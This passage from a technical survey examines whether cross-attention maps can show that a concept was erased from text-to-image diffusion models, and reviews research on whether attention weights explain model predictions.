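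In a U-Net, this indirect effect comes entirely from the image side. Every cross-attention layer computes its keys from the same text vectors at every step, so a value-only edit never changes a key. In newer multimodal transformers, each block updates the text vectors as well as the image vectors, so a changed value in one block can alter the keys in the next. The same can happen between layers in a language model.

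*SPARE* averaged its first-step maps over five layers. Even with a shared seed, a change to the values in an early layer could have changed the maps in later layers within that step, which weakens the argument the paper draws from those maps.

Lim, Won and colleagues (2025) measured the size of such shifts in *ConceptSplit*, although their goal was to add concepts, not erase them. They taught Stable Diffusion 2.1 new subjects from a few photos by training small additions to the keys, the values or both. They then tracked the entropy of the attention maps for "dog" and "cat" in one prompt, "A photo of a dog sitting next to a cat". In an ordinary run, entropy falls as the attention concentrates on each animal.

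| Model | Average change in entropy, "dog" | Average change in entropy, "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.0036 | −0.0045 |
| Values changed | −0.0030 | −0.0051 |
| Keys changed | −0.0003 | −0.0003 |
| Keys and values changed | −0.0004 | −0.0002 |

The changes are tiny because the researchers flattened the averaged maps with a softmax before computing the entropy, but the rows are still comparable. When only the values changed, attention sharpened at close to the original rate. Changing the keys almost stopped the sharpening and left the maps looking noisy. One prompt is weak evidence for the size of the effect, but the pattern matches the algebra.

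Lim and colleagues found that training only the keys disrupted the attention maps but taught the model little about what the subject looked like. In a test with one subject and no specified background, they scored how closely the model's pictures resembled the reference photos. Training only the values gave a similarity of 0.809, while training only the keys gave 0.175.

Researchers can also separate the effect of the attention map from that of the content by holding the map fixed. In *No Concept Escapes the Audit*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) search for text vectors that make a model behave as it does for a target concept. They found that an ordinary search tends to return vectors that work by re-routing the attention maps. They therefore also run each candidate with the keys from the original phrase and only the values from the candidate. This keeps the maps fixed, so a candidate can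 succeed only through the content it supplies. An auditor could make a similar swap between an original and an edited model, taking the attention maps from one and the values from the other, to see which accounts for the change in the picture.

### Which weights each method edits

What an auditor should expect from a map depends on where the developer made the edit. UCE, which Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, changes both the key and the value matrices. For each of them, it finds the new matrix W that minimises

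Σ ‖Wcᵢ − W_old cᵢ*‖² + Σ ‖Wcⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

The first sum runs over the concepts to erase and pushes the output for each target cᵢ, such as an artist's name, towards the old output for a replacement cᵢ*, such as "art". The second sum runs over concepts that should stay the same. An exact formula gives the solution, so the edit needs no training.

*TRACE* (2025) proves that if an edit gives a word the same keys and values as another word in every layer, head and step, the two words' attention scores and the content they deliver will also match. After a perfect edit of this type, the artist's name would produce the map that "art" would have produced in its place, so the map would look normal. UCE only approximates this, since it has to balance the two sums.

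MACE also changes both matrices. Lu and colleagues first adjust the keys and values of the words around the target, so that in a prompt about an airplane those words behave as if the prompt had mentioned the sky. They don't change the target's own keys at this stage. They then train small additions to both matrices to reduce the target's attention inside the object's outline.

The training loss in that second stage contains the attention map A but not the values V, so a layer's value matrix can affect the loss only by changing the queries in later layers. The value matrix in the last cross-attention layer therefore gets no training signal. As a result, this stage works mainly by reducing attention to the target's content.

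The two versions of ESD, from Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, divide the U-Net between them. Both train the model to steer its noise estimate away from the target. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention weights and suits targets that depend on a name, such as an artist's style. ESD-u changes only the other weights in the U-Net and suits targets such as nudity, which can appear when the prompt does not mention them. (The later UCE paper describes ESD-u as training only the cross-attention weights, which contradicts the paper that introduced it.)

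Other methods edit the text encoder. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2025) reports that AdvUnlearn resisted attacks best when it edited the text encoder. In *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* (2024), the updated weights include the feed-forward weights in all twelve encoder layers and attention weights in the last layer. These edits leave W_K and W_V unchanged but change C, so they can alter both the keys and the values.

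| Edit | What it changes | What to expect from the target's map |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | Key and value matrices | It resembles the map for the replacement |
| ESD-x | Cross-attention weights | It may change, but the training objective sets no direction |
| ESD-u | U-Net weights outside cross-attention | It changes only through the image features |
| MACE | Key and value matrices | It goes dark where the object would be, because training rewards this |
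| AdaVD | Value vectors during generation | It is identical in the first layer at the first step and may drift later |
| *SPEED* | Value matrices | It behaves as under AdaVD |
| Text-encoder edits | Text vectors, and through them keys and values | It may change, as may the maps for other words |

Most of these edits change a small part of the network. Deng and colleagues put the key and value matrices of cross-attention at 2.23% of the U-Net's parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.27% in SDXL. *Empty Space* (Novello and Tonello, 2026) puts the counts at 19 million and 340 million parameters. The two matrices in a layer are the same size, so a value-only edit to Stable Diffusion 1.5 changes about 1% of its U-Net.

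The table also suggests another explanation for the correlation that Saha and colleagues found between scattered attention and failed erasure. They compared methods that edit different weights. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) describes its version of RECE as an edit to the values and its version of UCE as an edit to the keys and values. If Saha and colleagues used the same versions, RECE should have produced more compact maps than UCE even if both had erased the target equally well. Their results for the two methods fit this explanation, but six methods are too few to separate the effect of the edit's location from that of its success. A fairer test would compare successes and failures of a single method.

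### Weighting attention by the size of the value vectors

One proposed repair is to include the values in the map. In *Attention Is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by the length, or norm, of the vector that the token contributes:

nⱼ = aⱼ · ‖vⱼW_O‖

Here aⱼ is the weight on token j, vⱼ is its value, and W_O is the matrix that the layer applies to a head's output. In BERT, a language model, special tokens with large weights often contributed very short vectors. With the correction, a sink that takes 83% of the weight but has a value close to zero therefore no longer dominates the map.

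Some value edits also show up in the norm-weighted map but not in the plain map. In the AdaVD example, the value shrank from (3, 1) to (0, 1), so its length fell from 3.16 to 1. If we ignore W_O and hold the attention weight at 0.665, the norm-weighted figure would fall from 2.10 to 0.67, while the plain map would not change.

The norm-weighted map depends on the length of the value vectors but not their direction. Suppose an edit replaced (3, 1) with (0, 3.16), which has the same length but no component along the target direction. The concept would be gone from the value, but the map would not change. Edits that substitute one concept for another, as UCE and *SPEED* do, could leave the map nearly unchanged in the same way, because "sky" may have about as long a value vector as "horse". For the key edit in the worked example, the map would show a larger contribution from the end-of-text token,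 but not how much of that contribution was horse. Because the map scores each token separately, it also misses cases where the vectors from two tokens partly cancel when the layer adds them.

A measure that tracked the concept would replace the length of each value vector with its component along a "horse" direction, then sum the weighted components over all tokens. In the worked example, this sum is the horse-content of 0.812. To compute it for a real model, researchers would first have to find the horse direction in every layer and show that it represents horses and not animals or fields in general.

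## Where can a concept remain outside the word that names it?

An auditor who watches the attention map for "horse" assumes that the concept reaches the image only through that word. This assumption failed in the worked example above, where the end-of-text token also carried some horse content. Real models have several such alternative routes, and the text encoder and the image network determine which ones a concept can take.

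CLIP, the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4, always returns 77 vectors. The prompt "a brown horse in a field" produces one start-of-text vector, six word vectors and 70 end-of-text vectors, because the software fills the unused positions with more end-of-text tokens. Each vector has its own column in the attention matrix, so the map for "horse" is one of 77 columns.

### End-of-text tokens

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TRCE*, tested this route by setting the cross-attention maps of more and more end-of-text tokens to zero. They used prompts that implied nudity without naming it, one for a man and one for a woman. The model drew a clothed man or woman when they zeroed all of the maps, but the nudity returned when they left just one or two active.

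This is better evidence than a before-and-after map, because the researchers changed the attention and observed the effect on the picture. But they show only sample pictures for one pair of prompts, with no counts. Unless the software rescales the remaining weights, zeroing so many columns also weakens the overall text signal, which could alter a picture by itself. That explanation doesn't fit the last step very well, though, since restoring one or two tokens out of about 70 should bring back little of the signal.

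A larger experiment in the same paper supports the same conclusion. The method's first stage changes the key and value matrices with a formula much like UCE's, so that vectors from 300 unsafe prompts produce roughly the same output as vectors from safe prompts. The researchers varied which vectors the formula used, then counted how often a detector found nudity in the resulting images. They tested 931 prompts by ordinary users and four sets of adversarial prompts designed to get past safeguards.

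| Vectors that the edit targeted | Nudity, user prompts | Nudity, adversarial prompts (average) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 34.7% | 70.1% |
| Keywords only | 22.8% | 53.1% |
| First end-of-text vector only | 5.1% | 9.8% |
| Both | 6.3% | 10.3% |

Targeting one end-of-text vector was enough because all the end-of-text vectors in a prompt are nearly alike, so a matrix that changes the output for one also changes it for the rest. Targeting the keywords as well did not improve the results. After the keyword-only edit, more than half of the adversarial prompts still worked, but an auditor who checked the keyword's attention map would have looked only at the place the edit had targeted.

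The comparison mixes two effects. Some adversarial prompts may contain no keyword, leaving the keyword edit nothing to act on. The end-of-text tokens may therefore have been summarising the whole prompt rather than storing a copy of one word's meaning. In either case, the keyword's attention map would not show the problem.

CLIP's training helps explain why so much meaning collects at the end of a prompt. CLIP learns to match captions with pictures by comparing each picture with the caption's end-of-text vector. *Padding Tone* (2025) describes a test in an appendix that kept only this vector from each prompt. The generated pictures still matched the prompts nearly as well as usual, with CLIP scores falling from 0.33 to 0.31 in Stable Diffusion 2 and from 0.34 to 0.30 in SDXL.

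### Padding tokens

*Padding Tone* mainly studies padding, the meaningless tokens that bring every prompt up to a fixed length, such as 512 positions in the generator FLUX. Language models mask padding so that it has no effect, but image generators usually process it like any other token.

The researchers encoded each prompt and an empty prompt made entirely of padding, then combined the two encodings in two ways. One mixture kept the prompt's word vectors but took its padding from the empty prompt, and the other kept the prompt's padding but replaced its word vectors. If a model can still draw the requested scene from the second mixture, the prompt's padding must carry some of its meaning. They ran 500 prompts with ten seeds each on six models.

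The table gives the kernel inception distance between each set of pictures and the pictures that the full prompt produces. A lower distance means the two sets are more similar.

| Model | Text encoder during training | Words only | Padding only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-UNet | Adapted to image generation | 7.37 | 0.48 |
| LDM | Trained with the image network | 0.88 | 4.53 |
| FLUX | Frozen | 0.01 | 14.52 |
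| Stable Diffusion 3 | Frozen | 0.01 | 15.74 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Frozen | 0.02 | 31.09 |

In LLaMA-UNet, which connects the language model LLaMA to an image network, the padding produced more faithful images than the words did. Most of the padding's meaning was in the part nearest the prompt. The first fifth of the padding gave a CLIP score of 0.30, the second 0.23 and the third 0.17. LDM's padding also carried meaning. In models with a frozen encoder, including SDXL, the encoder put almost nothing useful into the padding.

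FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 can still add information to the padding while generating the picture, because their image networks update the text vectors at that stage. To test this, the researchers repeated the swap before every attention block at every step. In FLUX, padding alone gave a CLIP score of 0.22, compared with 0.33 for the full prompt and 0.10 for the empty one. The padding seemed to hold visual character more than subject matter. For a prompt about a raccoon napping in a cosy living room, padding alone produced a cosy picture that did not match the description. Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL never update their text vectors, so their padding stays irrelevant.

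That result doesn't conflict with the *TRCE* experiment, which used Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the padding consists of end-of-text tokens. The swaps show which routes can carry a concept, but they can't show what remains there after a safety edit, because none of the six models had been edited. The FLUX result may matter more for a painter's style than for a horse, since a style consists mostly of visual character.

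### Other words in the prompt

A text encoder is a stack of attention layers, so the vector at a word's position describes that word in its context. CLIP's encoder is causal, meaning that each position draws only on itself and earlier ones. In "a brown horse in a field", 74 of the 77 positions can therefore contain information about the horse: "horse" itself, "in", the second "a", "field" and all 70 end-of-text tokens. The vector for "brown" cannot, because "brown" comes before "horse". T5, which FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 use alongside CLIP, is bidirectional, meaning that every position draws on every other, so its vector for "brown" can contain information about the horse too.

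Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, tested how much this mixing matters for erasure. Their method fine-tunes only the text encoder. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the vectors of nudity prompts from those of similar but harmless prompts, while the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable. The method normally does this at every position except padding. For comparison, the researchers hand-marked the words that expressed the concept in each training prompt and retrained the encoder to align only those positions.

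On Stable Diffusion 1.4, three sets of adversarial prompts succeeded 92.58% of the time on average before any edit. Aligning only the concept's words lowered this to 11.76%, and aligning all the words lowered it to 1.14%. Most of the difference came from one set, MMA, where the rates were 28.30% and 1.20%. On another set, Ring-A-Bell, both edits reduced the rate to zero. Aligning only the concept's words did slightly less damage to ordinary pictures.

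Farashah and colleagues conclude that attention inside the encoder spreads the concept to other words, and that the image network can still read it from any position left out of the training. That mechanism certainly exists, but the wider alignment is also a stronger edit, as its effect on ordinary pictures suggests, and some of its advantage may come from that. The two versions also share one set of encoder weights, so training on the concept's words must have changed the other positions to some extent. The researchers add that when a whole sentence expresses a concept without any particular word doing so, nobody can say which map to watch.

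Mixing also makes edits less exact. In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) calculated changes to the weights that should have had no effect on a chosen list of other concepts. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a classifier's accuracy on those concepts still fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points. The researchers attribute this mainly to positional embeddings, which the encoder adds to each word's vector to mark its place in the prompt, and say self-attention in the encoder makes the problem worse. In FLUX, they edited the embedding layers instead, before any mixing takes place, and the loss was 0.6 points. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

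### Prompts that never name the target

A prompt can evoke a horse without naming it by describing things that usually appear near one. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens after erasure. They collected words that often accompany each target concept in image captions and wrote prompts from those words, leaving out the target's name. They then generated about 200 pictures for most conditions and used an image classifier to check for the target.

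| Model | Target | Edit | Target appears when named | Target appears when only its surroundings are named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Horse | None | 100% | 75.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Horse | ESD | 20.0% | 33.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Horse | AdvUnlearn | 2.5% | 23.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Horse | STEREO | 0% | 7.5% |
| FLUX | Dog | None | 91.8% | 26.5% |
| FLUX | Dog | ESD | 22.0% | 8.5% |
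| FLUX | Cat | ESD | 17.0% | 9.5% |
| FLUX | Castle | ESD | 15.0% | 20.0% |

After every edit to Stable Diffusion in the table, horses appeared more often when the prompt did not mention them than when it did. After AdvUnlearn, which trains the model against adversarial prompts, they appeared nine times as often. An attention audit of the word "horse" cannot detect these cases, because the prompts don't contain the word and so there is no attention column for it.

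The FLUX figures are harder to interpret because the study gives no unedited indirect rates for cats or castles. The edit reduced the rate for dogs by about two-thirds, but the 20% for castles could be a large reduction or none. For SDXL, the study gives no indirect rates, but it reports how often the target still appeared after ESD when the prompt named it (1% for cats, 9% for castles and 23% for dogs) and how well the model could still draw related concepts. SDXL kept 90.9%, 85.0% and 77.1% of its original accuracy on the relatives of cats, castles and dogs. FLUX kept only 37.8%, 40.5% and 35.6%, although it stayed above 95% on unrelated concepts.

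Wang and colleagues argue that the indirect returns and the damage to related concepts have the same cause. They recorded the average cross-attention output for many prompts at one layer and one step, and estimated what share of a target's activations lie close to those of related concepts. This overlap, κ, was 0.81 for horses and 0.27 for castles in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then derived a lower bound on the damage:

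γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

Here ε is the highest chance that any prompt still produces the target, γ is the average shift in activations for other concepts, and L limits how quickly the chance of drawing something can change as the activations change. If κ is above zero, no edit can stop every prompt from producing the target and leave everything else unchanged. The proof needs an extra assumption, because κ is a share of the target's activations while γ is an average over prompts for other concepts.

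STEREO follows the predicted pattern. It almost eliminated indirect returns, but accuracy on related concepts fell to 32.0% of its original level when castles were erased, 14.7% for horses and 1.8% for dogs, which had the highest overlap (0.89). The bound doesn't explain all of this damage, since other methods erased castles about as thoroughly and did far less harm.

The study does not establish which part of the model adds a horse when the prompt describes only a horse's surroundings. CLIP may already encode some information about horses in the vectors of associated words, or the image network may have learned that such scenes contain horses. In SDXL's CLIP vectors, nine of ten concepts overlapped completely with others by the same measure, while in the T5 encoder of FLUX none of five did. Editing FLUX still damaged related concepts, which suggests that at least some of the connection lies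 in the image network. The researchers treat this comparison as descriptive only, because the models also differ in other ways.

### Inside the image network

Once information about a horse has entered the image's vectors, self-attention can spread it without using a word again. Deng and colleagues point out that concept-specific patterns survive in the self-attention layers after an edit to cross-attention. An edit that changes only the cross-attention key and value matrices leaves about 98% of the U-Net's parameters unchanged in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and 87% in SDXL.

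These percentages do not measure how much of the horse concept remains, because a concept could depend heavily on a few weights. But the edit removed nothing from the untouched layers, since their weights have not changed. Putting back the original key and value matrices would restore the original model exactly. Audits that start from a partly finished picture have also recovered erased concepts from models edited in this way.

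Deng and colleagues also edit self-attention. They run the same noisy picture through the network with and without the concept's name, find the positions where the cross-attention output differs most, and average the self-attention inputs at those positions. They then shrink the self-attention matrices along the resulting directions. They use cross-attention to locate where the model is drawing the concept, not to prove that the concept is gone. The comparison uses the layer's output, which depends on the values as well as the attention weights.

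Self-attention maps are a poor substitute for the missing word map because they show which image patches exchange information, but not whether that information concerns a horse or a cow. The residual blocks between the attention layers have no attention maps. In newer transformers, the boundary between text and image is less clear because a text position can pick up content from the partly generated image.

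### Widening the audit

Adding up the attention mass on every token that might carry the concept doesn't fix the problem in a U-Net's cross-attention, because the weights at each image position sum to 1. In "a brown horse in a field", the 74 token positions that can carry the horse receive all the weight except what goes to the start-of-text token, the first "a" and "brown", so their total depends only on the weights of those three tokens. Including those three as well would give exactly 1 for every model, edited or not.

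A wider audit therefore has to measure horse-content across all 77 token positions. The weighted sum of that content would include any carried by "field" or an end-of-text token, but the auditor would still need a reliable horse direction for each layer.

Swapping vectors avoids that problem, because the auditor only has to look at the pictures. But the auditor has to run the swap in both directions, because when two groups of tokens carry overlapping information, removing either may have little visible effect. In FLUX, replacing the padding with padding from an empty prompt left the CLIP score at 0.33, yet padding alone scored more than twice as high as the empty prompt. In models that update their text vectors, the auditor would also have to repeat the swap before every attention block.

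The audit would need to run prompts describing the target's usual surroundings on both the original and edited models. An indirect rate of 8.5% for dogs is informative only because the unedited rate was 26.5%. For edits that developers say reach beyond cross-attention, an auditor could put the original cross-attention matrices back into the edited model, a step taken from Deng and colleagues' training procedure. If the model then drew horses as well as it did before the edit, the rest of the network would have kept the ability.

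The content sum and the token swaps would still miss anything the chosen prompts do not activate. If an edit only disconnected the horse from every prompt that mentioned or implied one, the horse-content would be zero at all 77 positions, and no swap among those vectors would bring the horse back.

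## Do attention weights explain what a model does?

Looking at an attention map takes much less work than measuring horse-content or swapping text vectors, and it would be a reasonable shortcut if attention weights reliably showed which inputs a model had relied on. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether they do, at first mostly using small text classifiers, which label a passage as, for example, a "positive review". Nobody had applied a safety edit to these classifiers, so the results bear on audits only indirectly.

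### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019) argue in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and very different weights should produce a different prediction. They tested both conditions mainly on recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer averages those vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction.

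The first test compared attention with two other measures. Gradients estimate how much the prediction responds to a small change in each word's input, while the leave-one-out method deletes each word and measures how much the prediction changes. The test compared the measures' word rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. On the task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts, both averages fell to 0.14 or less. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other better than either did with attention.

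Attention weights agreed much more closely with gradients in a simpler network that processed each word separately, with a τ of about 0.65 for both film reviews and sports posts. In a recurrent network, the vector at the position of "waste" also contains information about the rest of the review, so the weight on that position isn't a weight on the word alone. CLIP's text encoder causes the same problem when it spreads information about "horse" over later tokens.

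One objection is that agreement between importance measures is a poor test unless one of them is already close to the truth. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, attributes this point to Neely and colleagues (2021), who found little correlation among a range of measures. Jain and Wallace also say that gradients and leave-one-out should not count as ground truth. The low correlations therefore show that the measures disagree, but not which are wrong.

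The second test avoids this problem. For each text, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network and its word vectors fixed and searched for new attention weights α′ that would

maximise JSD(α′, α) subject to ½ Σ |ŷ′ − ŷ| ≤ ε

Here α is the original set of weights, ŷ and ŷ′ are the predictions under the old and new weights, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed about 0.69. For classifiers, ε is 0.01, so the predicted probability could change by at most one percentage point.

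"Attention is not Explanation" reports that attention weights could often be changed almost as much as possible with little effect on the model's prediction. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive with either set. Randomly shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of only 0.006. The main exception was a task that involved detecting diabetes from hospital notes. When a patient had diabetes, a few words probably gave it away, and moving attention off them did change the prediction.

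### How many weights must go before the decision changes?

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance. They did not consider how those vectors related to the original words. To remove a vector, they set its weight to zero and scaled up the others to sum to 1. For example, if the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, removing the first vector leaves weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

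Their main models first attended to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences in the document. Removing the most attended sentence usually affected the output more than removing a random one, so the weights were informative. But removing that sentence changed the model's decision in only about 9% to 14% of documents, even though most documents had few sentences. The researchers suggest that several sentences often point to the same label, so removing one may not change the model's answer.

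They then removed items in order of attention weight, highest first, until the decision changed. If attention ranked importance well, this should have taken few removals, but removing items in order of gradient often took fewer. In every model whose encoder mixed information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did. In models with no such encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

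Mixing therefore partly explains why attention predicts importance poorly, as Jain and Wallace had also suspected. It isn't the full explanation, because Serrano and Smith tested the vectors after the mixing. They conclude that attention predicts importance "noisily", but warn that they tested only text classification and only the last attention layer of each model.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but argued that the alternative weights proved little, because Jain and Wallace had inserted them by hand, one text at a time, without showing that any trained network would produce them. An average film review in the data has 179 words, so the final layer combines 179 inputs into one score, and unsurprisingly many combinations give the same result. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's view, attention offers an explanation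 of a prediction, but not necessarily the only one.

They first checked whether the classifiers needed attention by training versions that always weighted every word equally. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Task | Learned attention | Uniform attention | Trained adversary | Adversary's divergence from the original attention |
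|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.409 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.481 |
| Film reviews, single sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.514 |
| Film reviews, full length | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.405 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped two news tasks because using uniform attention weights lowered scores by less than 0.01. If a model barely needs attention, changing the weights will have little effect, and we can't generalize from that result to models that do need it.

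The "trained adversary" in the table is their replacement for the hand-made weights. They trained a complete second network to make the same predictions as the first while attending to different words, by minimising

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where a is the adversary, b the original network, and TVD the same measure of change in the prediction that Jain and Wallace had limited to ε. A larger λ puts more pressure on the attention to differ. The adversary had to produce its weights with its own attention layer, and one set of parameters had to work for every text.

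This was harder than changing weights one text at a time, but the adversaries in the table still match the original networks' scores with very different attention. With a larger λ, the adversary for full-length reviews reached a divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum, and still scored 0.905. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that most of their results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, although they say the earlier experiment greatly exaggerated how easy it is.

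Their best evidence for attention comes from another test, in which they trained a simple network that processed each word separately and had to use attention weights taken from another model. On full-length reviews, it scored 0.863 with uniform weights, 0.905 with the original network's weights, and only 0.700 with an adversary's weights. The original network's weights therefore contained useful information about which words mattered. But the adversary's predictions were as good as the original's, so an accurate classifier can have attention weights that are a worse guide to which words matter than uniform weights.

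Tutek and Šnajder doubt that the trained adversary is strong evidence for or against attention as an explanation. The adversary has to copy the original model's mistakes as well as its correct predictions, which may push it towards similar attention. Very different attention is also hard to interpret, because the adversary may have found other words that really do support the answer. They preferred to change how the classifiers were trained, either by penalising the network when a word's vector drifted far from the word itself or by making it recover hidden words. They conclude that this makes attention more credible as a faithful explanation. They also cite Pruthi and colleagues (2019), who trained models to put little attention on certain words while still relying on them.

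Wiegreffe and Pinter say the answer depends on what people want from an explanation. They argue that another explanation doesn't undermine the first if explanations only have to be plausible, but agree that if explanations have to be faithful, it is a problem when a model can make the same prediction with very different attention. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that neither side has definitive theoretical support and that both rely mainly on experiments. Results also vary by task. Chaszczewicz cites Vashishth and colleagues (2019), who found attention more informative on tasks other than single-text classification.

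### When the output does not determine the weights

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) shows algebraically that the problem extends beyond recurrent networks. Suppose three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 0.5. Attention weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 give an output of 0.5, and so do weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The weights differ, but every later layer receives the same input.

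Real value vectors have many entries, and each entry adds a number that the new weights must reproduce. The new weights must also sum to 1. So if a head attends to n tokens and its value vectors have d entries, there are at least n − d − 1 independent ways to change its weights without changing its output. The weights must stay positive too, but softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a small enough change always keeps them positive. In BERT, where d is 64, at least one such change exists once a text has 66 tokens.

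The same algebra applies to cross-attention. CLIP supplies 77 text vectors, so any head whose value vectors have fewer than 76 entries can produce the same output from different attention maps. Even in larger heads, weight can move among the 70 or so end-of-text tokens with little effect on the output, because their vectors are nearly alike.

Brunner and colleagues propose "effective attention", which removes the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output. In BERT, this correction removed a large peak on the token that separates sentences. The corrected weights can be negative, which makes them harder to interpret as shares of attention.

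Two papers reply to this argument. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) counts an alternative set of weights only if the head's own queries and keys could have produced it, which may rule out many alternatives. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, use a slightly different correction that keeps the weights summing to 1. They report that swapping one corrected set for another changes a model's predictions, which supports a causal role for attention.

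Naim and Asher also claim to prove that their corrected weights are never negative, but a small example contradicts this. If three tokens have values 0, 1 and 2 and weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the projection gives corrected weights of about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. These sum to 1 and produce the same output as the original weights. The method may still help to identify which part of the attention matters, but its results are not always shares.

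### High attention can push the other way

Softmax attention weights are always positive, but a token's content can count for or against an output. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, tested how often this makes an attention map misleading. They removed the input with the highest weight and checked the model's confidence in its original prediction. If the confidence rose, that input had counted against the prediction.

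This happened in 31% of cases on restaurant and business reviews, 28% on news topics and 40% on questions about pictures. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which can be negative, cut the rates to 2%, 3% and 6%. The comparison favours gradients somewhat, because a gradient estimates the effect of a small change and the test measures the effect of a larger one. The failure rates for plain attention don't depend on that comparison. However, removing an input can also disrupt a model's output because the model has rarely seen incomplete inputs.

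The problem could easily arise in an edited image generator. Because ESD trains a model to steer away from the target concept, the edited model might attend strongly to "horse" and use the information from that word to avoid drawing a horse. That would fit the compact maps that Saha and colleagues found after successful edits, but nobody has tested whether the target word steers those models away from the concept.

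### Changing attention in language models

Later researchers moved from classifiers to language models and changed the attention directly. Dangal and Shakya (2026) suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help a model retain earlier context. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, they added a constant to the attention scores of these tokens in every layer and head. At the highest setting, the average attention on them rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

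The extra attention did not significantly help GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B. In OPT-1.3B, it helped by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and hurt by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, so the net effect was close to zero. It made LLaMA-3.2-3B worse by up to 5 points. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens matter because of the information in their vectors, and that the amount of attention they receive mostly reflects the computation rather than controlling it.

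The evidence for this conclusion is limited. The models had at most 3.2 billion parameters, and the LLaMA results come from only two random seeds each. The researchers confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions back, although many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. The rise was small in absolute terms, from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B. The researchers report the effects as changes in "degradation", which their methods section defines only as a fall in attention with distance, so it is unclear how directly they measured the models' predictions.

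They also say that the rate at which attention falls with distance does not predict how well a model retrieves facts, but their figures don't support this well. At 80 tokens, attention had fallen by 92% in GPT-2, 90% in LLaMA-3.2-1B and 82% in OPT-1.3B. The models ranked the right name above three distractors in 10%, 58.5% and 84% of trials respectively, so OPT-1.3B retained the most attention and also did best. A comparison of three models of different sizes can neither establish a link nor rule one out.

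Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades (2026) show in *Concept-Grounded Attention* how an attention statistic can make an ineffective mechanism seem to work. They added a learned bias meant to direct a language model's attention towards relevant concepts. With the bias on, the model gave 2.76 times as much attention to the concepts it needed as to distractors, but the ratio was exactly the same with the bias off. The bias was about ten thousand times smaller than the scores it was meant to change, and it altered no answers.

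Text can also receive a lot of attention without changing a model's behaviour. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of inserted text in 36 matched cases. The kind that received the most attention had no effect on behaviour, and the only kind that had an effect received less. The study averaged attention over all the heads in one layer, so it could have missed a few heads that mattered.

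Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, found such heads. They gave language models multiple-choice questions that the models normally answered correctly, then added a persuasive passage that led them to a wrong answer. To find the cause, they ran the model with the passage, replacing one component's output at a time with its output from a run without the passage. Most replacements made almost no difference, but those for a few heads in the middle layers restored much of the probability of the correct answer.

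These "decision heads" copy whichever answer option they attend to. The persuasive passage moves their attention from the correct option to the wrong one, and the model's answer changes accordingly. The researchers found the same mechanism in four families of models. Here attention explains the output, and the evidence is much stronger than a correlation because they changed the internal computation and observed the result.

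This is compatible with the null results. Dangal and Shakya applied the same bias to every head, whereas Sun and colleagues identified particular heads and worked out what they did with the content they received. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, caution that such tests can also miss important heads. If two heads do the same job, removing either one may have little effect, so researchers would have to remove both to see that the job mattered.

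### From explaining an output to auditing a model

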